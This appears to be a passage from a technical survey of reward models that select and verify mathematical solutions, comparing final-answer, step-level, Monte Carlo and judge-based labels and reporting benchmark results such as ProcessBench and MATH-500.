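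Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, made a similar comparison with a very small reward model. On GSM8K, the ranking loss gave 85.9% and separate judgements gave 83.9%. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the difference was 0.3 points, less than the variation between training runs. The ranking loss thus seems slightly better.

Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B beat the majority vote. With eight candidates per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it averaged 68.9% over seven test sets, against 66.2% for the vote. The first process reward models of Zhang and colleagues, about a tenth of its size, had fallen short of the vote on this test. The advantage shrank with stronger generators, from 3.9 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.6 with the 72-billion one. With the largest generator, the reward model did clearly worse than the vote on one of the seven sets, the science and mathematics questions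 of MMLU STEM (80.1% against 84.9%).

On harder problems, more labels do little for a reward model unless its base model is large enough. *AceMath* tracks reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters during training. On grade-school problems, all the models improved steadily with more data. On Olympiad and college-level problems, the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved, but those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion hardly did.

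### V-STaR

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, train on pairs of right and wrong solutions without adding a scoring layer. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which defines the score of a solution y to a problem x as

r(x, y) = β log [ V(y | x) / G(y | x) ].

V is the probability that the model in training would write the solution, and G is the probability that the fine-tuned model it started from would write it. The POLAR team also used this relation between rewards and probabilities. Training makes correct solutions more probable relative to incorrect ones, and at test time the candidate with the highest V is selected.

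Hosseini and colleagues collected solutions in three rounds, with 16 per problem in each round. After each round they retrained the generator on the correct ones, so that later rounds contained harder mistakes for the reward model to learn from. With Llama 2 generators, the method was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate in mathematics than earlier self-training and verification methods. A reward model of the 2021 type, trained on the same data, gained nothing on GSM8K from more than four candidates. However, the team trained both types through a small set of added weights, and the 2021 type might do better with full training.

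### Errors in the labels

Some labels are wrong because the program fails to recognize a right answer. In a collection of about 255,000 solutions, Li and Zhu had a language model recheck those that their program had not accepted as right. This changed 3.1% of all the labels, and 98% of those changes were from wrong to right. *AceMath* describes a different remedy, which is to rank the candidates with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and train on the highest-scoring right ones and the lowest-scoring wrong ones. A low-scoring "wrong" solution is less likely to be a right one that was mislabeled. The gain was small, from 67.1% to 67.4%. The answer key also had a weakness, since its answers came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini.

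The other kind of error is counting a solution as right when its reasoning is bad, and better matching cannot fix it. In the cosine problem, one candidate applies the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) once, going from 208° to 28° (strictly −28°, which has the same cosine), and gives a wrong answer. Another candidate applies it twice, going from 208° to 28° and then to 152°, and gives the right answer. The ranking loss then trains the model to score the solution with two errors above the solution with one.

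A large training set reduces the harm from counting faulty solutions as correct when their final answers are right. If a false identity leads to wrong answers far more often than right ones, a model that can detect it will still learn to give low scores to solutions that use it. Cobbe and colleagues' reward model gave a low score to one solution with a correct answer but a faulty explanation, even though such solutions counted as correct in its training. They hand-picked that example, so it shows only that this can happen.

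How much the flaw matters depends on how often bad reasoning leads to a right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this was very rare on MATH-500 when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning. The paper suggests that a mathematical problem allows so many possible solutions that an invalid one seldom reaches the right answer. The human annotators of ProcessBench found flawed steps in solutions with right answers much more often, especially on Olympiad problems, although they assessed solutions from older models and counted any wrong step.

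Best-of-N tests usually don't reveal that a reward model tolerates flawed solutions, because they too grade the chosen solution by its final answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a model can even look better on these tests. The tolerance matters more to a student who wants to learn from the solution, or to a developer who wants to train another model on it. A problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to compare, in which case solutions can't be labelled by their final answers.

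### HSRM and the generator's internal states

A reward model that reads text has to process each candidate from the beginning, although the generator already computed a hidden state for every token while writing it. HSRM (hidden-state reward model), which Li and Zhu published in August 2026, scores candidates from those hidden states. It takes the hidden state at the end of each step, compresses it to 256 numbers, passes the sequence of steps through a two-layer network and averages the result to give one score. HSRM has 2 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the generator.

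Li and Zhu trained HSRM on final-answer labels with the same kind of ranking loss that Yang and colleagues used. They sampled 64 candidates per training problem but needed only 500 problems for GSM8K, 150 each for MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and 20 for AIME, a difficult American competition. With the smallest generator, increasing the number of GSM8K problems from 25 to 500 raised accuracy from 83.4% to 86.2%.

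They tested HSRM on the four sets with four Qwen3 generators of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and eight candidates per problem. HSRM matched or outperformed EORM, a 55-million-parameter reward model that reads the text, in 15 of the 16 combinations of set and generator. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is about 3,500 times larger than HSRM, did about equally well on GSM8K and better on the harder sets, most clearly on AIME. But HSRM needs only about 1/100,000 as much computing per candidate.

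The hidden states seem to account for most of HSRM's performance. For the smallest generator on GSM8K, Li and Zhu trained a text-reading model of about the same size as HSRM. It scored a correct candidate above an incorrect one for the same problem 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 71% for HSRM. A model with two million parameters evidently can't infer from the text what the hidden states already contain, although a much larger one can.

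HSRM's lead over much simpler rules is small. Li and Zhu also tried several such rules, including choosing the shortest candidate and choosing the one to which the generator had assigned the highest probability. Compared with the best of these rules for each combination of generator and test, HSRM was better in 12 of the 16, equal in two and worse in two, and its largest advantage was 2.4 points. The comparison favours the simple rules, because a developer would not know in advance which of them works best in each case.

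Many recent generators, including Qwen3 in one of its modes, can write a long deliberation before their final solution. In that mode, HSRM ranked candidates better when it read only the part after the deliberation. With the 4-billion-parameter generator on MATH-500, the chance that a correct candidate outscored an incorrect one rose from 67% to 88%. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states from the deliberation can reflect ideas that the generator later abandons. The accuracy of the selected answers rose much less, from 86.3% to 87.0%.

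A developer can use HSRM only with access to the generator's hidden states, which companies usually don't provide when they offer a model over the internet. Li and Zhu also trained a separate HSRM for each generator. The method worked with Llama generators as well, but it didn't achieve most of the available improvement. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, HSRM chose a correct solution for 56.8% of the problems and EORM for 52.3%, while at least one of the eight candidates was correct for 87.1%.

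## Training the model on step-by-step labels

A step label records whether one step of a solution is correct. In the cosine candidate, step labels mark the third step as wrong, whereas a reward model trained on final answers has to infer from many other examples which of the five steps is wrong. Lightman and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem. It is worst on hard problems, where most of the generator's solutions contain an error, so marking another one wrong adds little information.

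Step labels can also mark errors that final-answer labels do not show, such as those in the solution that applies the false identity twice and still reaches the correct answer, 152.

Since no short program can check the steps, the first developers who wanted step labels paid people to write them.

### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of label on the school problems of GSM8K. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, defined as a step that is false or must be undone to reach the correct solution. The steps before it counted as correct and the rest as wrong. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Because the set was small, the process reward model started from the parameters of the trained outcome reward model.

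Each reward model chose among 96 candidates per problem by a weighted vote. The final answer was wrong for 14.8% of problems with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model, compared with 22.3% for a plain majority vote. Among solutions with right answers, annotators found a wrong step in 4.4% of the outcome model's and 3.5% of the process model's. That difference is too small to mean much, since the outcome model's figure is 0.6% if both annotators had to report an error and 8.3% if only one did.

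Uesato and colleagues also found that the outcome model's predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. In school arithmetic, a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, as ProcessBench also shows, so the two kinds of label usually agree.

Lightman and colleagues made the comparison on the harder competition problems of MATH, with far more labels. Their collection, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They included 4,500 problems from MATH's test set and held back the other 500, which became MATH-500.

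Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and makes progress. A neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and labellers could also use this label for ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading remark. All other steps are negative. The neutral label let the team decide later how to treat doubtful steps, and they eventually counted them as positive. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions.

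Most of the labelled solutions are what the OpenAI team calls convincing wrong-answer solutions, which reach a wrong answer but which the best process reward model at the time scored highly. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so it can learn more from their labels than from labels on obvious mistakes. The team collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds, so that each round included solutions that the latest version had wrongly scored highly. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. In a simulation with smaller models, randomly chosen solutions needed about 2.6 times as many labels to give the same performance as solutions chosen in a similar way to the team's. Retraining the selecting model during the simulation was unstable and brought no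 further gain.

Labelling stops at the first negative step in nearly all of PRM800K. This saves work and makes the comparison with outcome labels easier to interpret. Both kinds of label show whether every step in a solution is right, and the step labels add only the location of the error when the solution is wrong.

### The 2023 comparison with outcome training

With 1,860 candidates per problem, the process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the 500 held-back problems. The outcome reward model did slightly better than a majority vote, and the process model did much better than both. Its lead grew with the number of candidates.

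The two reward models trained on different solutions, so this result doesn't show that the step labels were responsible. The outcome model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions in total as PRM800K, and none had been selected for convincing errors. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the training solutions were identical. Human labels for enough solutions would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model to label the training data for much smaller models.

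The team trained the small models on the same solutions under three labelling schemes. The first used the large model's step labels, up to the first error. The second used a single label per solution, "correct" only if the large model accepted every step. The third used a check of the final answer. Each small model then chose among 500 candidate solutions per problem. Step labels gave the best results at every training-set size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large model came next, and final-answer checks did worst.

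Final-answer checks probably did worse than the large model's whole-solution labels because they accept solutions with bad reasoning. The same large model also supplied the step labels, so the further gain from those must come from showing where the error is. The experiment's weakness is that it used a model instead of human labellers, and small models may find another model's judgements easier to learn than a person's.

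The DeepMind result is compatible with this one. In the small-scale experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many final-answer labels, and the DeepMind team had labels for only 1,560 solutions. Step labels did better when both kinds of label covered the same number of solutions.

### Monte Carlo labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to label steps without human annotators. A language model, called the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to a given step, and finishes the solution several times. A program then compares the final answers with the answer key. The soft label for the step is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is "correct" if at least one completion does, and "wrong" otherwise. If 3 of 8 completions are right, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is "correct".

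The Math-Shepherd team used eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Given 256 candidates per problem from a fine-tuned Llama 2 generator, their process reward model picked a correct solution for 44.5% of MATH-500 problems. An outcome model reached 40.4% and a majority vote 39.4%. The process model also did better on MATH than one they trained on PRM800K. They attribute this partly to having four times as much data, and partly to the PRM800K solutions coming from GPT-4 and reading differently from the Llama generator's.

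To check the labels, the team labelled 160 steps of GSM8K solutions by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time with four completions, but agreement fell when they used more. A short calculation explains why extra sampling can hurt. If the completer reaches the right answer from a step with probability q, then with K completions

P(hard label "correct") = 1 − (1 − q)^K.

If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step is labeled "correct" with probability 34% when K = 4 and 57% when K = 8. In a very hard problem, the completer may also succeed only 10% of the time from a correct step, which is then labeled "wrong" with probability 43% when K = 8. Increasing K makes both steps more likely to be labeled "correct", which is right for only one of them. No value of K separates the two, because the completer's success rate q is the same for both.

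Soft labels partly avoid the first problem, because 0.1 is a low target. But the correct step in the hard problem also gets a target of about 0.1. Eight completions give only a rough estimate of a proportion. If the true probability is 0.375, the standard error is 0.17.

### Why recovery corrupts the label

The cosine candidate shows how a capable completer can produce a wrong label. The completer receives the first three steps, ending with the false identity. It may correct the sign error by going back to cos 208° and applying the correct identity, which gives 152. It may also apply the false identity a second time and reach 152 by accident. Either way, the completion matches the answer key, so the false step receives credit.

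Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, give a real example in which the completer recovers from an obvious error in the sixth step. When they also completed solutions from 1,000 steps in PRM800K, some steps that human labellers had marked wrong still led to right answers.

Better completers do not remove this problem, because they are also better at recovering from wrong steps. A weak completer can cause correct steps to be marked wrong because it cannot finish the problem. Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trace both failures to what the method measures. A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, as a value model does in reinforcement learning. This differs from whether the step itself is correct, which should not depend on which model continues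 the solution.

Sun and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing the success rate after the step by the success rate from the bare problem. (They also weight each completion by its probability.) A step counts as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. If 3 of 8 completions succeed after the step and 7 of 8 succeed from the bare problem, the ratio is 0.43 and the step counts as wrong. If only 4 of 8 succeed from the bare problem, the same 3 successes give a ratio of 0.75 and the step counts as correct. Unlike a fixed threshold, the ratio takes account of how hard the problem is for the completer. Small reward models trained on their 50,000 labelled steps chose better among 128 candidates than models trained on the Math-Shepherd data. With candidates from the generator Gemma2-2B, for instance, they reached 38.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 34.6% for the Math-Shepherd models.

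### Cheaper searches for the first error

Completing a solution eight times from every step takes a lot of computation. Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google (2024) showed in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* that a binary search needs fewer completions if only the first error matters. Their method, OmegaPRM, starts in the middle of a solution with a wrong answer. If any completion from there succeeds, the first half is presumably sound and the search moves to the second half. If all fail, it moves to the first half. In the paper's example, completions succeed 25% of the time after step 4, 50% after step 6 and never after step 7, so three checks identify step 7 as the first error. For a solution of M steps with k completions per check, the number of completions grows with k log M instead of kM, so sixteen steps need about four checks.

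OmegaPRM also keeps the completions and searches the wrong ones for their first errors. It favours wrong completions that began from a point where most others succeeded, which automates OpenAI's preference for convincing wrong solutions. Luo and colleagues collected 1.5 million step labels this way. Their reward model, combined with voting, raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%, although voting alone would have produced some of that increase.

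The search depends on the completer not recovering from errors. In the cosine candidate, if a single completion after the third step reached the right answer by luck, the search would move to steps 4 and 5, and the real error would count as correct.

Later methods vary the number of completions per step. Sun and colleagues draw more completions for difficult problems and start the binary search earlier in the solution, because errors tend to come sooner in these problems. This takes 64% less computation than checking the steps in order. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, begin with six completions per step and draw up to 32 if the estimate remains uncertain. They report 76.2% on MATH-500 for their reward model with the generator GLM-4-9B, but they also list MATH-500 as a source of their training problems, so that figure may be inflated. More completions give a more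 precise estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, but that chance still doesn't measure whether the step itself is correct.

### Three sources of labels compared

A language model can also supply training labels by reading the problem and the solution and marking each step right or wrong, without generating any completions. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources of labels, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The table gives ProcessBench results for process reward models trained on each source. The last two columns are for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets in ProcessBench.

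| Source of labels | Training samples | Average ProcessBench score | First error found | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The two rows with Qwen data use the same problems and solutions and differ only in their labels. The judge's labels gave the better score overall, but on GSM8K the Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0, against 60.9 for the judge's labels and 68.2 for the human ones. This is consistent with the calculation above. The completer nearly always succeeds after a correct step on school problems, so repeated failures are good evidence of an error, but on Olympiad problems it often fails after correct steps too. A reward model trained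 on such labels learns to reject correct work, and this one rejected nearly half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions.

The comparison with human labels is less controlled, because PRM800K contains different problems and its solutions come from a different generator. The model trained on human labels still had the best ProcessBench score, with the fewest training samples. Although those labels covered only MATH problems, the model also did best on the two Olympiad-level sets. The order reverses when the same models choose among eight candidate solutions, so ProcessBench scores alone aren't enough to decide which labels to use when training a model for selection.

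### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources of labels with a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed. A reward model trained on the samples that passed did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

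When Monte Carlo labelling and the judge agree on the first error, the label is more likely to be right, because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. As an invented example, suppose that Monte Carlo labelling misplaces the first error in 30% of solutions and the judge in 20%, independently of each other. Both are then right in 56% of solutions and both wrong in 6%. Even if they always chose the same wrong step when both were wrong, fewer than 10% of the solutions that pass the filter would have a wrong label. In practice the failures are not fully independent, since a step that is hard for the judge may also be hard for the completer. The filter probably also removes a larger share of the hard problems, because the two methods are more likely to disagree on them.

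Hard and soft labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered samples, as they had for the Math-Shepherd team, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. The Qwen team argues that a correct step should have a target of 1, and that a soft label of 0.6 makes the distinction between right and wrong steps less clear. They also tested stricter hard labels, which counted a step as correct only if more than one of its eight completions succeeded. Performance fell as the required number rose, presumably because more correct steps in hard problems were then labelled wrong.

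The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on filtered hard labels, and it averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench. It chose correctly among eight candidate solutions 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for majority voting, which had outperformed the team's first versions.

### uPRM

Consensus filtering still requires an answer key and a large judge model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) introduces uPRM, a method that uses neither an answer key nor step labels. It derives its training signal from the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step.

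To test the hypothesis that step j contains the first error, the method writes a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j. The score of the hypothesis is

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t), summed over the steps t before j,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for the two signs. Suppose that the model gives the cosine candidate's first two steps a plus with probability 0.9 each, the third with 0.4, and the last two with 0.6 each. Then an error at step 3 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.49, and a fully correct solution one of 0.12. (The probabilities are invented.)

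As described so far, uPRM is a judge model that doesn't write out a verdict. It also scores several solutions together, placed in sequence in the same text, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A set of labels scores well if it is consistent across the batch. Giving every solution the same label can therefore score well, so the researchers had to add a correction for this. They then trained a copy of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to produce labels with high joint scores. The finished reward model reads one solution at a time.

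On ProcessBench, uPRM scored 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. The same language model scored 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 when it judged each solution separately by the formula above. Joint training therefore helped most on the hardest problems. uPRM's average of about 48 is still far below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

In best-of-8 selection, uPRM chose correctly 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical model trained on PRM800K's human labels. But eight other process reward models all scored between 60.0% and 60.8% on the same test, so the test hardly distinguishes good labels from poor ones. The paper also reports a gain of 6.9 points over the majority vote, from a tree search in which the reward model guides a very small generator, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, step by step. Plain best-of-N selection with the same generator gained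 about 4 points. With larger generators, the benefit over voting was smaller.

The method also relies a little on human judgement. The training solutions come from PRM800K, for which OpenAI picked out instructive errors using an answer key and a reward model trained on human labels. A developer who started from random solutions might get a weaker result.

### Linking the steps to the final answer

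Two other methods from 2026 keep step labels but make the scores of successive steps depend on one another. In conditional reward modelling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, introduced, the model predicts for each step t the probability h(t) that the solution first goes wrong there, given that it was sound until then. The probability that a solution of T steps is right is then

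S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step probabilities, but only after training. Here the product, S, is part of the training loss. For a solution with a right final answer, the loss is −log S. For a solution with a wrong one, it is −log(1 − S) plus a term that rewards the model for placing the first error at the labelled step. The step labels come from the Math-Shepherd data, so some wrong steps are still labelled correct because the completer recovered from the error and reached the right answer.

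With 32 candidates per problem, the conditional model chose a correct solution for 56.6% of MATH-500 problems, 1.4 percentage points more than the best of four other reward models trained on the same data. Majority voting scored 45.2%. With eight candidates, an ordinary process reward model did better than the conditional model, 54.2% to 53.0%.

The product can only fall as a solution gets longer, so a solution that makes an error and then corrects it can never regain its score. Recent generators often correct themselves in this way. Reasoning state propagation, from Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allows for it with two probabilities per step. The break probability a is the chance that the step spoils sound reasoning, and the repair probability b is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If v(t) is the probability that the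 reasoning is sound after step t, then

v(t) = v(t − 1) × (1 − a(t)) + (1 − v(t − 1)) × b(t).

If b is always zero, this reduces to the product above. For an example with a repair, suppose that v is 0.97 after two steps of the cosine solution. The third step uses the false identity and has a break probability of 0.85 and a repair probability near zero, so v falls to about 0.15. If the fourth step then points out the mistake and returns to cos 208°, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.80, v rises to 0.82.

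This design also lets a developer mix the two kinds of label. Step labels train v at the steps they cover. Final-answer labels train v at the last step, and the formula passes the adjustment back to earlier steps. Because PRM800K stops at the first error, human labels contain very few repairs, and the model must learn about repairs mostly from final answers. Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many solutions from the AceMath training data that had only final-answer labels. It averaged 74.4% on MATH-500 across six generators and pools of 8 to 128 candidates. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on far more step labels, averaged 74.1%.

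Removing parts of the method shows what each kind of label contributed.

| Version | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Final-answer labels only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both, without repair | 73.6% | 64.5 |
| Both, with repair | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to final-answer labels improved answer selection by only 0.2 points, but improved detection of the first error by 9.6 points. The small gain in selection seems to conflict with the 2023 result, in which step labels made selection much better. However, OpenAI's step labels covered solutions from the same generator that wrote the test candidates, while Gan and colleagues had only a fifth of those labels and tested on candidates from other generators. Their final-answer labels were also cleaner than usual, since the AceMath team had filtered out doubtful ones. A developer who only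 needs to pick final answers and has a large answer key may therefore gain little from paying for step labels.

### From step scores to one score

Common ways to turn the step scores into a single number include multiplying them, taking the lowest score and taking the last. These methods can rank the same two candidates differently.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
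| Six steps at 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.99, 0.80, 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The product favours the shorter candidate despite its doubtful second step, because the longer candidate's six scores slightly below 1 lower the product more than one much lower score does. The minimum favours the longer candidate, whose weakest step has a higher score. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and the longer candidate is riskier. If 0.95 is just the score the model usually gives sound steps, the product penalizes length for no good reason, and the minimum is safer.

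With human labels, it has made little difference whether a solution's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the minimum was slightly ahead, 77.8% to 77.4%.

With Monte Carlo labels, neither multiplying the step scores nor taking their minimum has a sound justification. Each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Suppose a correct solution opens with an unusual idea and scores 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98, while a wrong one starts well and deteriorates, scoring 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. The wrong solution ranks higher by product (0.25 to 0.21) and by minimum (0.50 to 0.40). The correct one ranks higher by last score (0.98 to 0.50), because that score is based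 on the whole solution, when little is left to predict.

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared ways to combine step scores in several process reward models. The last score worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. The Math-Shepherd team had used the minimum with Monte Carlo labels, so their published results may understate what their model could do. But a developer who uses only the last score is treating the process reward model as an outcome reward model, and can no longer reject a candidate for one bad step in the middle.

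The rule has exceptions. In reasoning state propagation, the last score is the natural choice because it already includes all the earlier steps. uPRM learns to find the first error, which should favor multiplying the step scores, but Gadetsky and colleagues found that the last score worked marginally better. A developer with a few hundred problems and an answer key can try all three methods on the same step scores with almost no extra computation.

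## Models that write a critique before they score

A critique-writing reward model writes out its checks in words before giving a verdict, as GRAM-R² does for pairs of answers. Most of the reward models described so far instead read a solution once and return numbers. To check the third step of the cosine candidate, a critique-writing model might test the claimed identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), with θ = 208°. The left side is −0.883 and the right side is 0.883, so the step is wrong. A model that returns only a number has to reach the same conclusion without writing down intermediate results.

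### From a written verdict to a score

Best-of-N selection needs a number, but a critique ends in a word. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, get the number from the model's next-token probabilities. After criticising a step, their model has to write "Yes" if the step is correct and "No" if it isn't. The probability of "Yes" is the step's score. If the model writes N separate critiques of the same step, the score is the average:

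score = (1/N) · Σ P("Yes" | problem, steps so far, critique i).

A single critique tends to give a score near 0 or 1, because "Yes" becomes very unlikely once the critique has concluded that an identity is false. Averaging the scores from several critiques produces finer gradations and reduces the effect of one bad critique. Suppose that four critiques of the false identity give "Yes" probabilities of 0.03, 0.10, 0.92 and 0.05. The third critique missed the error, but the average is 0.28, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the step still counts as wrong.

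A developer can also ask an ordinary language model to rate a solution on a scale, with no extra training. The usual method keeps only the most likely rating, which often produces ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the model gives each of two candidates a 15 with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 gives the first an 18 and the second an 8. The usual method scores both candidates 15, while averaging scores the first 16.2 and the second 12.2.

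On a set of programming tasks, the usual method tied in 27% of comparisons. Using the probabilities of 20 ratings instead of one raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised this share from 74.7% to 77.4%. Kwok and colleagues tested selection on programming, robotics and medical tasks. Their only mathematical result is that their scores made reinforcement learning on MATH about 1.1 times as efficient, so the benefit for choosing between mathematical solutions is uncertain.

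Writing critiques takes much more computation than scoring a solution in a single pass. A scoring model processes all the tokens of a solution in parallel, while a critique-writing model must write its critique one token at a time. Suppose a five-step solution has 300 tokens and each critique of a step has 400. One critique per step then takes 2,000 tokens, and eight per step take 16,000, over fifty times the length of the solution. The generator could use the same computation to write more candidate solutions. On problems from the American competition AMC, Zhao and colleagues found that generating more candidates and taking a majority vote worked better when the token budget was small, and that critiques worked better only when it was large.

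### GenPRM

GenPRM is a process reward model that writes an analysis and a short computer program to check each step. Its 23,000 training examples all come from the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Zhao and colleagues sampled solutions to each problem until they had both right and wrong ones, and dropped the problem if 2,048 samples did not include both.

They labelled the steps with a ratio of Monte Carlo success rates, as Sun and colleagues did, but divided by the success rate just before the step instead of the rate from the bare problem. They counted a step as correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. This rule gave a ProcessBench score of 75.2, compared with 73.2 for hard labels and 72.3 for a stricter rule that rejected any step that lowered the success rate.

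QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, then wrote the critiques. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long deliberation before it answers. For each step, QwQ-32B wrote an analysis and a Python program, and received the program's output before giving its verdict. When the output contradicted the analysis, the model sometimes corrected the analysis. A consensus filter like the Qwen team's then removed about 51% of the solutions.

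They trained models of three sizes on the remaining examples. The table gives their ProcessBench scores.

| Parameters | One critique per step | Average of eight critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which only outputs scores, reached 78.3. The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM outperformed it when averaging eight critiques, but not with one. The Qwen model was also trained on about fifteen times as many examples. This ratio somewhat overstates how much less training GenPRM needed, because each of its examples contains long critiques and took a lot of computation to produce.

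A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same labels to answer "Yes" or "No" without a critique scored 60.0, about 15 points less than GenPRM with one critique. Part of this difference may arise because GenPRM also learned from the reasoning in its training critiques, which came from a larger model, QwQ-32B. When simply prompted to judge, QwQ-32B scores 83.7, higher than any version of GenPRM.

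The written analysis matters much more than the programs. With eight critiques, a version trained only on analyses scored 78.8, one trained only on programs scored 69.6, and the full model scored 80.5. The full model still scored 79.9 when it wrote its programs but nobody ran them.

### Prompted reasoning models as judges

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared their trained process reward models with language models prompted to find the first error in a solution. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, while their best trained model scored 78.3. Prompted models that don't deliberate at length did much worse, with GPT-4o scoring 61.9 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 61.2. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a version specialised in solving mathematical problems, scored only 45.5, so a model that solves problems well isn't necessarily good at finding errors.

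Trained models had not closed this gap by November 2026. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a critique-writing model that sees the whole solution and its own verdicts on earlier steps when it judges a step. Seeing the later steps helps with solutions in which the generator explores a wrong idea and then abandons it. In the paper's analysis, it reduced the share of cases in which the model misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. The finished models scored 74.3 with 4 billion parameters and 75.8 with 14 billion, still far below o1-mini, a model from 2024. But on PRMBench, another test of step checking, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.9 and o1-mini 68.8.

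A developer who can use a strong reasoning model and has only a few hundred solutions to check therefore has little reason to train a dedicated reward model. Training makes more sense when a small model has to check very many solutions, for example during reinforcement learning. Gadetsky and colleagues found with uPRM that training can improve a small model considerably. Training can also be worthwhile for checking proofs, where some trained models have outperformed stronger prompted ones.

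### Building training data for proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key, and people who can grade hard proofs are expensive to hire. For *ProofVerifier* (originally titled *Proof-RM*), Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 20,904 proofs with less than 100 hours of human work. They estimate that checking every proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours.

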